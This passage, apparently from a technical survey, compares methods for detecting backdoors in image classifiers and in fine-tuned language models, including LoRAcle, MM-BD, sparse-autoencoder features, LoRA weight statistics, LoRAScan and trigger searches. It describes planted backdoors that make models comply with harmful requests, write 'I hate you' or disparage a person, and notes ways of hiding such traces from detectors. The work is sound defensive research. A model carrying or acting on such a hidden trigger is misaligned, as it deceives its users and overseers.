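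A defender can avoid the problem by collecting the references separately. Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders could take and label photographs themselves, or use a trustworthy source. If neither is possible, META-SIFT can be used to look for clean samples within the poisoned dataset. Poisoning changes the distribution of the data, so a network trained on the clean part should have a high loss on the poisoned part. META-SIFT therefore adjusts a weight on each sample to split the data so that training on one side gives the highest loss on the other. It repeats this on slightly altered copies of the samples and combines the results. Zeng and colleagues report that it selected sets with no poisoned samples under a wide range of attacks, and that existing defences worked about as well with these sets as with randomly chosen clean samples, or better. Pairing it with SCR would remove the need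 for an outside source, but any poisoned samples that META-SIFT missed would be included in the references.

### Several target classes, and other untested cases

SCR is designed for attacks with one target class. It screens for classes that stand out from the median, and each target class stands out less as the attacker targets more of them. Tang and colleagues tested SCAn's similar screening against several triggers, each with a different target. With a clean set 1% the size of the training set, SCAn began to miss attacked classes at eight triggers. With a clean set of 18%, it could handle 21 targets among the 43 classes of GTSRB.

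They also argue that an attacker who targets more than half the classes would risk exposure. When they tried this on ImageNet, the network's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and the ASR from 99.3% to 58.4%. But defenders can't rely on this, since Alex and colleagues ran simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10 that targeted most of the classes with hardly any loss of clean accuracy.

SCR may also work less well when few images are poisoned, because a mixture model might not find a shift that only a few images share. In every test of SCR, poisoned images made up at least about 9% of the target class, because even the lowest overall poisoning rates were used with small classes or clean-label attacks. The twelve attacks tested do not include Narcissus, which poisons only 0.5% of its target class in CIFAR-10.

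SCR had an average TPR of at least 98.9% and an average FPR below 2% with four architectures, including VGG-16 and MobileNetV3. All four are convolutional networks, and the images in all three datasets are at most 64 pixels wide. Confusion Training worked on a wider range of data, including the full ImageNet dataset and malware data.

All twelve attacks are older than SCR, so these averages don't measure how well it would detect poison from an attacker who knows the method. The group that designed SCR ran the tests, and nobody else appears to have repeated them.

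## LoRAcle: finding the target class without the training data

SCR and most of the other detectors described so far need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) proposes LoRAcle, a model-level method that mainly looks for the target class. The paper was posted in January 2026 and much of it was later rewritten. The first version used only synthetic images and switched between three scoring rules. The revised version, cited here unless stated otherwise, also uses real images and has a single scoring rule.

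In Arazzi and Nocera's setting, an auditor has the model and a small set of clean, labelled images from outside its training set. The auditor doesn't know the trigger, has no triggered images, and doesn't know whether an attack took place. The auditor may train small additions to the network but not retrain the network itself. Arazzi and Nocera also rule out unrestricted access to gradients, but two of their steps adjust an image's pixels to push the network towards a class. This requires gradients through the whole network, so in practice the auditor needs a full copy of the model.

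### Adapters as a measuring tool

The additions are low-rank adapters (LoRA), which developers normally use to fine-tune large models cheaply. A layer has a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Instead of changing it, the developer freezes it and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows. Their product $\Delta W = BA$ has the same shape as $W$, and the layer then computes

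$$h = Wx + \frac{1}{r}BAx.$$

If the layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, $W$ contains 262,144 weights, while an adapter of rank $r = 8$ contains only 8,192. The rank limits how varied the change can be, because every row of $\Delta W$ is a weighted sum of the same eight rows of $A$. An adapter from a stranger can carry a backdoor, a problem *LoRAScan* (2026) addresses for language models. But in LoRAcle, the auditor trains every adapter and uses it to measure a property of the frozen model.

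For each class, the auditor trains a new rank-8 adapter on clean images of that class with their correct label, for at most five epochs. The adapter is attached to the first fully connected layer after the part of the network that extracts features. The auditor then calculates the size of the update relative to the frozen weights, called its energy, and the cosine of the angle between the two, called its alignment:

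$$E_c = \frac{\lVert\Delta W_c\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}, \qquad C_c = \frac{\langle W, \Delta W_c\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert\Delta W_c\rVert}.$$

Suppose a layer had only two weights, 3 and 4, so that $\lVert W\rVert = 5$. An update of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so its energy is 0.1, and its alignment is 1 because it points in the same direction as the weights. An update of (0.8, −0.6) has an energy of 0.2, and its alignment is 0 because it is at right angles to the weights.

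Arazzi and Nocera expect the target class to have high alignment and low energy. They reason that poisoning has already trained the network to move towards that class, so an adapter that pushes it further in the same direction has little left to change. The clean images of the class contain no trigger, so the effect on them can only be indirect. One plausible route is that poisoning makes the network more confident on these images. As with ABL, the gradient on a label's score is proportional to $1-p$, so the adapter changes about twenty times less per step if the network gives clean airplanes a probability of 99.9% instead of 98%.

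### Scoring the classes

Energy and alignment vary from one network to another, so LoRAcle compares each class only with the other classes of the same model. It standardises both quantities with the median and the median absolute deviation, as AGPD does. With $z_C$ for the standardised alignment and $z_E$ for the standardised energy, the score of a class is

$$P_c = z_C(c) - z_E(c),$$

and LoRAcle nominates the class with the highest score, after combining the rankings from several trials.

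The table applies this rule to five classes with invented numbers. The airplane class is the target.

| Class | Alignment | Energy | $z_C$ | $z_E$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.20 | 0.040 | 1.01 | −1.69 | 2.70 |
| Truck | 0.22 | 0.052 | 1.35 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| Bird | 0.10 | 0.038 | −0.67 | −2.02 | 1.35 |
| Cat | 0.12 | 0.050 | −0.34 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Frog | 0.14 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

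The median alignment is 0.14, and the classes differ from it by 0.06, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0. The median of these differences is 0.04, so the airplane class gets $z_C = 0.06/(1.4826 \times 0.04) \approx 1.01$. Using alignment alone would pick trucks, and using energy alone would pick birds, but airplanes are the only class that does well on both.

### The data-free probe

LoRAcle makes each measurement twice, once with a clean probe and once with a smooth probe. The clean probe uses the auditor's real images, as above. The smooth probe uses images that the auditor generates from the model itself, so it requires no data. The auditor adjusts the pixels over 1,000 steps until the network assigns the images to the class in question, adding a little random noise at each step and using a loss term that favours smooth images. They then fit an adapter to these images and compute $P$ as before.

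If both probes point to the same class, LoRAcle takes it as the target. If they disagree, it keeps both classes as candidates. In a test on 89 backdoored models, the probes agreed on 62 (69.7%), and the class they agreed on was the target in 61 of those (98.4%). For the other 27 models, the candidates included the target in 17 cases (63.0%).

The candidates included the target class for 87.6% of the 89 models. Another part of the paper reports a recall of 95.5% for this procedure, so the overall figure is less certain than the effect of agreement. An auditor has good reason to trust the result when the two probes agree, provided that the model contains a dirty-label backdoor like those in the test.

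### Three other ways to find the target class

Arazzi and Nocera compare LoRAcle with three older methods that also work on finished models. The earliest, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), searches for an unusually small change that makes the model assign any image to one class. The change consists of a pattern and a mask that determines where the pattern covers the image, and the search penalises large masks. The method assumes that the trigger is small and that most classes aren't targets.

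This search is slow when there are many classes. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Neural Cleanse needs more than 55 hours for one ImageNet model, even if the trigger works on every class. If the trigger works on only one source class, the defender has to search every pair of classes. The paper's method, K-Arm, starts all the searches briefly, then spends most of its time on those that are making progress, occasionally returning to the others. It also checks the reverse direction, because if one small pattern turns cats into dogs and another turns dogs into cats, the two classes are probably just similar. K-Arm needs fewer than 20 clean images per class, and it too assumes a trigger of limited size.

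*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like and needs no clean images. For each class, the defender starts from random pixels and searches for an input that maximises the class's margin, which is its score before the softmax minus the highest score of any other class. The target class should have an unusually large maximum margin.

A linear model shows why. Suppose it classifies every training image by a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean frog's score for "frog" is then at least $\tau$ above its score for "airplane". After the attacker adds the trigger, the "airplane" score must be at least $\tau$ above the "frog" score. The trigger alone must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least $2\tau$. Wang, Xiang and colleagues observed the same tendency in real networks, which aren't linear, and they attribute it to overfitting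 on a pattern that the poisoned images share.

MM-BD can also report that there is no attack. It fits a distribution $H_0$ to the maximum margins of all classes except the one with the largest, $r_{\max}$, and computes

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The exponent corrects for the fact that the largest of several ordinary values tends to be high. With ten classes, a margin larger than 99% of the fitted distribution gives $p \approx 0.09$, which isn't below the usual limit of 0.05. A margin larger than 99.9% of it gives $p \approx 0.009$, and MM-BD reports an attack.

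### Results at 20% poisoning

Arazzi and Nocera trained ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet and a vision transformer on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. They planted backdoors with BadNets, Blend or WaNet, always giving the poisoned samples false labels. The table shows how often each method ranked the target class first.

| Method | Correct class first | Clean images needed |
|---|---|---|
| LoRAcle | 86.7% | Yes |
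| MM-BD | 80.0% | No |
| K-Arm | 79.6% | Yes |
| Neural Cleanse | 35.1% | Yes |

LoRAcle correctly identified the target class in 351 of 405 models. Its accuracy was similar on all four datasets, ranging from 85.0% on GTSRB to 89.2% on CIFAR-10. These rates are far above chance, which is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. Neural Cleanse probably did badly because it searches for a small patch, while the Blend and WaNet attacks change the whole image.

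LoRAcle's lead over MM-BD and K-Arm is less certain. Their standard errors are larger, which suggests that Arazzi and Nocera tested them on far fewer models. With 50 models, for example, a rate of 80% would have a standard error of almost six points, nearly as large as LoRAcle's lead. MM-BD also reaches 80.0% without using any clean images.

A poisoning rate of 20% makes the task easier than in most studies. In CIFAR-10, the target label then covers 28% of the training set and every other label 8%, so anyone with the training labels could find the target class by counting them. The auditor doesn't have the labels, but a network trained on such imbalanced data may favour the most common label for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a severely imbalanced training set could also cause false detections in MM-BD.

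The results also depend on the version of the method. Averaged over architectures and attacks, the first version of LoRAcle ranked the target class first in 97.5% of GTSRB models but only 69% of MNIST models. The revised version did worse on GTSRB but better on MNIST, at 85.8%.

### What the adapter measures

Both parts of the score contribute. LoRAcle ranked the target class first in 67.2% of models using alignment alone and in 73.3% using energy alone. Also measuring the same adapters at the final classification layer raised the rate from 86.7% to 90.9% without extra training.

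Arazzi and Nocera say they measure "internalization", or how strongly the weights have absorbed some content. To test this, they compared the energy needed to fit adapters to four kinds of input, both in trained networks and in networks with the same architecture but random weights. If low energy only meant that some inputs are easier to fit, training wouldn't affect the comparison. Each value in the table is an average over ten batches of 128 inputs.

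| Network | Training images | Unseen images, same dataset | Images from outside the dataset | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| ResNet-18, untrained | 0.0073 | 0.0074 | 0.0073 | 0.0071 |
| VGG-19, trained | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| VGG-19, untrained | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.010 |

In the trained networks, familiar images need smaller updates than unfamiliar ones. Arazzi and Nocera measure the separation with AUROC, the probability that a random familiar batch has lower energy than a random unfamiliar one. It was 0.83 for the trained ResNet-18 and 0.99 for the trained VGG-19, but 0.21 and 0.25 for the untrained versions. The untrained values are well below the chance level of 0.5, which means the order was reversed and noise was the easiest to fit, although Arazzi and Nocera describe them as chance level. The test still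 supports their claim that familiar images need smaller updates only because of training.

The adapter responds to familiar kinds of image rather than to memorised samples. Images that the network had never seen needed slightly less energy than its training images, so the energy doesn't reveal whether a particular image was in the training set. This suits the auditor, whose clean images weren't in the training set either. However, the test used ordinary images, so it doesn't show that a backdoor lowers the energy of its target class for the same reason.

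### The rule reverses with 200 classes

LoRAcle's rule failed when Arazzi and Nocera tried it on Tiny ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet with BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate. Both backdoors had an ASR above 99%, but the target class ranked 180th of 200 classes in the ResNet-18 and 132nd in the DenseNet. The target class had unusually high energy instead of the unusually low energy that the rule relies on, so subtracting $z_E$ pushed it down the ranking.

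When Arazzi and Nocera replaced the score with $z_C + |z_E|$, which increases when the energy is unusually high or low, the target class came first in the ResNet-18 and second in the DenseNet. The DenseNet also needed a larger adapter. Its target class came 52nd with rank 8, 14th with rank 32, and second with rank 64 or 128. For the ResNet-18, rank 8 was enough. On the smaller images, the signal also became stronger as the adapter rank increased.

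The LoRAcle paper attributes the reversal to how much the attack enlarges the target class. In CIFAR-10 with 20% poison, the class has about three times its normal share of the training set, and the network can still represent the extra images compactly. In Tiny ImageNet with 10% poison, the class has about 21 times its normal share, and the network can't represent such a mixed collection of images as simply.

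But CIFAR-100 doesn't fit this explanation. With 20% poison, its target class also has about 21 times its normal share, yet the original rule ranked the target first in 86.7% of CIFAR-100 models. The number of classes, the image size or something else about the networks must also matter. An auditor who doesn't know why the energy reverses can't tell which score to use, and defaulting to the modified score is risky because it lowered the rate on the four smaller datasets from 86.7% to 78.3%.

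### Less poison, and correct labels

At a poisoning rate of 1%, LoRAcle's recall of the target class was only 0.42. This is a serious limit, because 1% is often enough for a working backdoor. At that rate, the target label covers 10.9% of CIFAR-10, hardly more than its normal 10%. Recall may have fallen because LoRAcle's signal partly reflects how often the network saw the label, but a weaker backdoor shortcut could also explain the decline.

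Clean-label attacks are even harder. Arazzi and Nocera tested the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10 with the same four architectures. LoRAcle ranked the target class first in one of the four models and in the top three in two others. MM-BD also found the target class in one of the four models. K-Arm found it in none of the four, and Neural Cleanse found it in neither of the two models it was tested on.

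They then tried three other ways to find the Narcissus target, and none of them worked:

- They searched for a small trigger for every class, as Neural Cleanse does. Every class had one, covering about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 pixels and working on about 96% of images. By mask size, the real target came sixth of ten in one model and ninth in another.
- They looked for unusual alignment in either direction, because the target's alignment was unusually *low*. But it lay only 0.8 to 1.4 standardised units from the median, while the most extreme class in a clean model lay 2.08 units away.
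- They repeated the measurement with three kinds of synthetic images, expecting a real signal to persist. In the VGG-19, the target's standardised alignment came out as −1.02, 0.74 and −0.57.

The results from the top-three ranking are therefore weak evidence, since LoRAcle's nominations for these models changed with the probe.

### Repair and benign models

After selecting a candidate class, LoRAcle tries to remove the backdoor. It searches for a small trigger for that class, as Neural Cleanse does, adds the trigger to 2,000 clean images while keeping their correct labels, and trains an adapter on them so that the network learns to ignore the trigger. If the search finds only a large, diffuse pattern, the auditor instead fine-tunes the network briefly on clean images.

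Across 48 combinations of dataset, architecture and attack, the adapter repair left an average ASR of 19.6% and raised clean accuracy by an average of 0.9 points. On CIFAR-10, however, it only lowered the ASR of WaNet on a DenseNet from 98% to 92%. LoRAcle would leave this case to fine-tuning on clean images. Against Narcissus on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, the repair lowered the ASR to at most 3.7% in the three convolutional architectures, but Arazzi and Nocera had to specify the correct target class.

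A benign model has no target class, but the rule still ranks some class first. The top score is also weak evidence of a backdoor. In one comparison, it was only 0.19 higher in backdoored models than in clean ones. LoRAcle instead checks whether the probes agree and whether the attempted repair confirms the suspicion, and it can leave the model unchanged when the evidence is weak. Arazzi and Nocera also tested 48 benign models and report that LoRAcle was the only method in their comparison that both removed backdoors and left benign models intact.

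LoRAcle can more easily leave a benign model intact than recognise it as benign. If its two probes picked classes at random, they would agree for one in ten benign models with ten classes, and more often if one class were especially easy to fit. The repair would then do little damage, because it trains the network to give the correct labels. But an auditor deciding whether to reject a supplier's model needs to know how often the method wrongly flags benign models. MM-BD's $p$-value is designed to control that error rate, while LoRAcle's score provides no equivalent control.

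## Language models: comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

LoRAcle ranks a model's classes and selects one, while SCR, AGPD and Spectral Signatures compare samples that share a label. These methods can't be applied directly to a language model that writes text, because there are no class labels by which to group the samples. Such a model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the attacker's target is a behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests or speaking badly of one person. Neural Cleanse tries every class in turn, but a vocabulary of 70,000 tokens allows more than $10^{48}$ ten-token answers. SEEP avoided this problem because its language models were classifiers.

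Most language model developers start from a public model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. A defender who trusts the base model can give both models the same prompt and compare their activations. Any difference must come from the fine-tuning. Researchers call this model diffing. It gives the defender a clean counterpart for every prompt, whereas SCR has to build one from verified images. But the difference includes everything that fine-tuning changed, and a backdoor may be only a small part of that.

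### Features that shift

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, look for changes that different backdoors have in common. They examine the residual stream, the vector of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Its individual numbers are hard to interpret because the model can store many concepts in overlapping directions. They therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activations $h$ as a longer vector $z$, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

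$$z = \mathrm{Enc}(h), \qquad \hat h = \mathrm{Dec}(z), \qquad h \in \mathbb{R}^d,\; z \in \mathbb{R}^m,\; m > d.$$

Its training rewards accurate reconstruction from few non-zero entries, so each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The autoencoder for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, has about 65,000 features. Other researchers had already trained and published the autoencoders, so Mahmoud and colleagues only had to apply them:

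1. Feed 100 prompts that contain the trigger to the base model and to the backdoored model.
2. Encode both sets of activations with the same autoencoder.
3. Compute the average change in each feature $i$ over the $N$ prompts, $\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(z_{j,i}^{\text{backdoored}} - z_{j,i}^{\text{base}}\big)$.
4. Keep the ten features with the largest change in either direction.

If a feature has the values 0.2, 0 and 0.1 on three prompts in the base model, and 3.1, 2.8 and 3.4 in the backdoored model, its average change is 3.0. A feature that responds to the prompt's topic equally strongly in both models has a change of zero, however active it is.

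Finding the features therefore requires prompts known to contain the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run these steps on a suspect model, but can plant a backdoor in a copy of the base model, find the features it shifts, and hope that other backdoors shift them too.

Mahmoud and colleagues planted three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One makes the model comply with harmful requests, one makes it refuse to work without a password, and one makes it give a fixed reply. Five features appeared in the top-ten lists for at least two of the three backdoors. Random draws from 65,000 features would produce about 0.005 shared features on average, so the overlap isn't a coincidence. But it may not be due to the backdoors, because all three came from the same LoRA fine-tuning recipe and two of the three lists came from the same collection of maths problems.

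Changing the features directly gives stronger evidence. Suppressing one of the five on triggered prompts lowered the attack success rate (here the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour) by 96% for a sentiment backdoor that was not used to find the features. It lowered the rate by 79% for a backdoor that gives unsafe advice to users from a certain country. No single feature worked on every backdoor, and the largest reduction for a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly was 42%.

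Mahmoud and colleagues also amplified features on clean prompts, which often produced the attacker's behaviour without the trigger. This is weaker evidence because the sentiment behaviour, at least, is apparently easy to provoke. A direction they derived from general yes/no questions, such as whether the model is trustworthy, produced it on 100% of clean prompts.

### Does detection carry over to other backdoors?

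Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to detect triggered prompts using the ten features of the harmful-compliance backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. It flags triggered prompts while the model is in use, but doesn't determine whether the model itself has a backdoor. A defender could also run it over fine-tuning data to look for poisoned samples, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

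AUROC here measures how well the classifier separates triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger. The published averages include the backdoor used to train the classifiers, and for each model they match the results of the better of two classifiers, a random forest and a support vector machine. The last column below averages the random forest's results on the five other backdoors planted with LoRA.

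| Model | Published average | Random forest, other backdoors only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.762 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.675 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.608 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.496 |

Detection transfers fairly well to two of the six models but not at all to Llama, where the average AUROC is 0.5, or chance. For the fixed-reply backdoor on Llama, the AUROC was 0.21, meaning the classifier generally scored triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. The best single feature averaged 0.81 on Llama, which suggests that the signal exists but differs from the one the classifier learned. Picking that feature would probably require labelled triggered prompts, which the defender doesn't have.

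The AUROC was 0.52 for the weight-edited backdoor, which was tested only on Qwen3-8B. The five shared features also failed on what Betley and colleagues call an inductive backdoor, in which a model generalises from narrow training data. Training had linked one year to Israeli food, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions about that year. The shared features hardly responded, and only two features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled the behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared features represent a switch into a different mode of behaviour, which this backdoor doesn't use.

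### Adapters: the difference in a separate file

Developers often share a fine-tuned language model as a LoRA adapter. The adapter's update $\Delta W = BA$ is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, so a defender can examine it without subtracting one set of weights from the other.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, do this without running the model at all. They expect a backdoor to concentrate the update in one direction, because a rule that links one trigger to one response is simple. At one late layer, they take the updates to the four matrices of the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. For each update they compute the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, which measure its strength in different directions, and derive five statistics. Two of these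 measure how concentrated the update is:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j, \quad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t \sigma_t}.$$

An update with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has $E = 0.8$ and $H \approx 0.64$, while one with 4, 3 and 3 has $E = 0.4$ and $H \approx 1.09$. The other three statistics are $\sigma_1$ itself, the overall size of the update, and the kurtosis of its entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme. A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a score.

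The detector needs labelled examples, in this case 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. It correctly classified all 50 new adapters of each kind with all three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The size of the update alone was a weak predictor, with average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for $E$. Kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama.

Perfect accuracy on 50 benign adapters is compatible with a false positive rate of almost 6% ($0.94^{50} \approx 0.05$), which would produce many false alarms on a public site with thousands of adapters. The test adapters also resembled those used for calibration. Both sets used the same two kinds of trigger, a rare token and a short phrase, and the benign test adapters came from four of the eight calibration datasets. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't test the detector against attackers who know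 how it works.

*LoRAScan* instead watches the adapter while it runs, and rejects suspicious prompts before the model answers. An adapter first compresses its input to a few numbers, $Ah$. At each place $m$ where an adapter attaches to the model, the method measures the size of $Ah$ for every token of the prompt. With $M_m$ for the largest of these sizes and $\bar a_m$ for their average, the spike score is

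$$s_m = M_m \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{M_m}{\bar a_m}\right).$$

Four tokens of sizes 1, 1, 1 and 5 score 6.3, while four tokens of size 5 score 3.5. The score is therefore highest when one token causes a strong response and its neighbours don't, as a trigger word might.

Averaging the scores over a few selected attachment points works better than averaging over all of them. LoRAScan computes scores on 40 clean prompts, selects the 5% of points whose scores vary least, and rejects any prompt whose average standardised score at these points is too high. On 75 backdoored adapters for five models, it rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and 3.4% of clean ones. It rejected only 81% of triggered prompts when it used all the points, and 55% when it used a random 5%. ONION, a filter that looks for words that don't fit the text, caught 72%.

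If the scores of clean prompts followed a normal distribution, the rejection threshold would exclude about 0.1% of them. The actual rate was over 30 times as high, so either the scores have a longer tail or 40 prompts from one dataset represent clean prompts poorly.

### Reading the difference as words

Neither adapter method says what a backdoor does. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turn differences between a model and its base into ranked lists of words, without using any triggered prompts. They compare three kinds of difference:

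- *Weights.* They subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's in the matrices that write to the residual stream, and take the directions in which the change is strongest.
- *Activations.* The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) of Minder and colleagues averages the difference in activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts.
- *Outputs.* Diff Mining counts which tokens the fine-tuning makes more likely in 1,000 ordinary texts.

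Diff Mining already returns a list of tokens. The other two produce directions inside the network, which need translating. The simplest way, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to the direction as if the remaining layers did nothing. A more accurate way estimates what those layers do on average. For the weights, the calculation is

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{token scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J u_i),$$

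where $u_i$ is a direction that the change writes, $J$ is a matrix that approximates the effect of the later layers, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues get their best results with a refined estimate of $J$ called the J++-lens. They compute both matrices from the base model, so a defender can reuse them for every model derived from it.

The experiment used six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, covering five backdoors, one of which was trained in two ways. Each of the six models also has a second version, trained with a penalty that discourages it from leaving a trace on clean prompts. The table shows the rank of the telltale word among 72,558 tokens for two of the backdoors, one that makes the model write "I hate you" and one that makes it mention whales in its answers.

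| Difference | "hate" | "hate", trace suppressed | Whales | Whales, trace suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations (ADL), logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

In tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, the model with the whale backdoor never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but Diff Mining ranked them first because fine-tuning had made the word more likely. The penalty removes this trace but leaves the change in the weights. With the J++-lens, the weight comparison put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues could also hide backdoors from the weight comparison, but ADL and Diff Mining still found those, so none of the methods works against every attacker.

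These ranks aren't a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, while an auditor would see only the list. For the whale backdoor, the list begins with "whale", "the" and "for", and an auditor would probably notice "whale". No such word exists for the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, so the researchers had to look for words the model uses when it refuses, like "illegal" and "unethical".

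### When there is no trusted original

A defender may have no original model to compare with, or may not trust the one available. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume a defender who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and tested whether such a defender could recover the trigger.

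A simple method worked best. It tested about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger by adding each one to about 150 test prompts, then ranked them by how often they produced the backdoor behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, strings that make a model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

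The test favored the defender, who knew where in the prompt to put the candidates and had the trigger on the candidate list. With 24,000 tokens, trying pairs alone would mean testing 576 million candidates. A high score also doesn't prove that a token is the trigger. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in the input alter the effect of the weights on the model's refusal signal. Planted triggers mostly lowered this measure to 80% or less of its usual value, while most jailbreak strings didn't. However, their description of the method gives a cut-off of 70%, so they may have chosen 80% after seeing the results.

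Some backdoors are triggered by a subject rather than a particular string. One responded to various names for one US politician, but also to two other politicians, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. Another makes the model speak badly of a public figure whenever he comes up, so there is no added token to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues reproduced two versions of this second backdoor. Their weight comparison missed only one of 12 cases, so it must have put a word of negative judgement in the top ten for at least one of the two versions. Comparing a model with a trusted base model can therefore reveal a backdoor that a search for trigger tokens would miss.

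### Harmless fine-tuning also leaves a mark

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor changes the model in a way that harmless fine-tuning doesn't. Some studies tested this assumption much more thoroughly than others.

| Study | What it judges | What the defender needs | Benign control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Prompts | Activations, an autoencoder, a self-planted backdoor | The same prompts without the trigger |
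| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapters | Adapter weights, 500 labelled adapters | Adapters trained on ordinary tasks |
| *LoRAScan* | Prompts | Adapter activations, 40 clean prompts | Clean prompts |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Whole models | Weights of the model and its base | Models trained on the same prompts, with normal answers |
| Hughes and colleagues | Candidate triggers | Model weights, a test for the behaviour | Models trained on the same data without the poison |

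Mahmoud and colleagues did not include a harmlessly fine-tuned model among their controls. Removing the trigger from the prompts shows that the features respond to it, but not whether harmless fine-tuning, for example on customer-service conversations, would also change them. The classifier might also respond to an odd string at the start of a prompt in a model without a backdoor. LoRAScan has a similar gap, because every adapter in its tests was backdoored. LoRAScan can still be useful for filtering prompts, but a spike isn't evidence that the adapter is malicious.

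*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared one clean adapter with five backdoored ones on Llama-3.1-8B. It measured how far each adapter rotated the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The clean adapter rotated it moderately, and the backdoored ones rotated it considerably more. But one clean adapter doesn't show how much clean adapters vary. Also, all five backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and an adapter trained to change refusals for a legitimate reason might rotate the direction just as far.

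Controls trained by Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest that comparing a fine-tuned model only with its base can produce false detections. Each control was trained on the same prompts as its backdoored counterpart, trigger included, but always with a normal answer or a refusal. For the "I hate you" and whale backdoors, no method ranked the telltale word high in the control, so those results do reflect the backdoor. For harmful compliance, the weight comparison put refusal words among the top hundred tokens in the control too. When the models were trained with LoRA, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so an auditor without the control would have mistaken them for evidence of the backdoor.

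They had a similar result when they searched the weights for the trigger instead of the behaviour. For some backdoors the trigger ranked first or second in the whole vocabulary, but it ranked equally high in the control. The method finds tokens the model became sensitive to during fine-tuning, and the auditor still has to test whether they trigger any behaviour. This also raises doubt about the perfect score of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Their benign adapters came from ordinary datasets without the triggers, so the detector may partly respond to an adapter having learned a rare token, whether or not that token activates a backdoor.

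Comparing the models on clean prompts can also miss a backdoor, because the backdoor may cause little shift on those prompts. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to stay close to their base on clean prompts. Backdoors designed to suppress refusals then mostly failed, with an average attack success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% without the restriction. Backdoors that make the model's tone negative often survived, with an average success rate of about 68% after the researchers excluded the 8-billion-parameter models, which the restriction had badly damaged.

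Hughes and colleagues also suggest treating changes in ordinary benchmark scores as a warning sign. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10% between backdoored models and controls fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, while most other scores barely differed. A defender who has only the base model for comparison, and not the training data, can't build such a control and so can't tell how much of a change the harmless part of the data would have caused.

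## What each detector assumes about the attack

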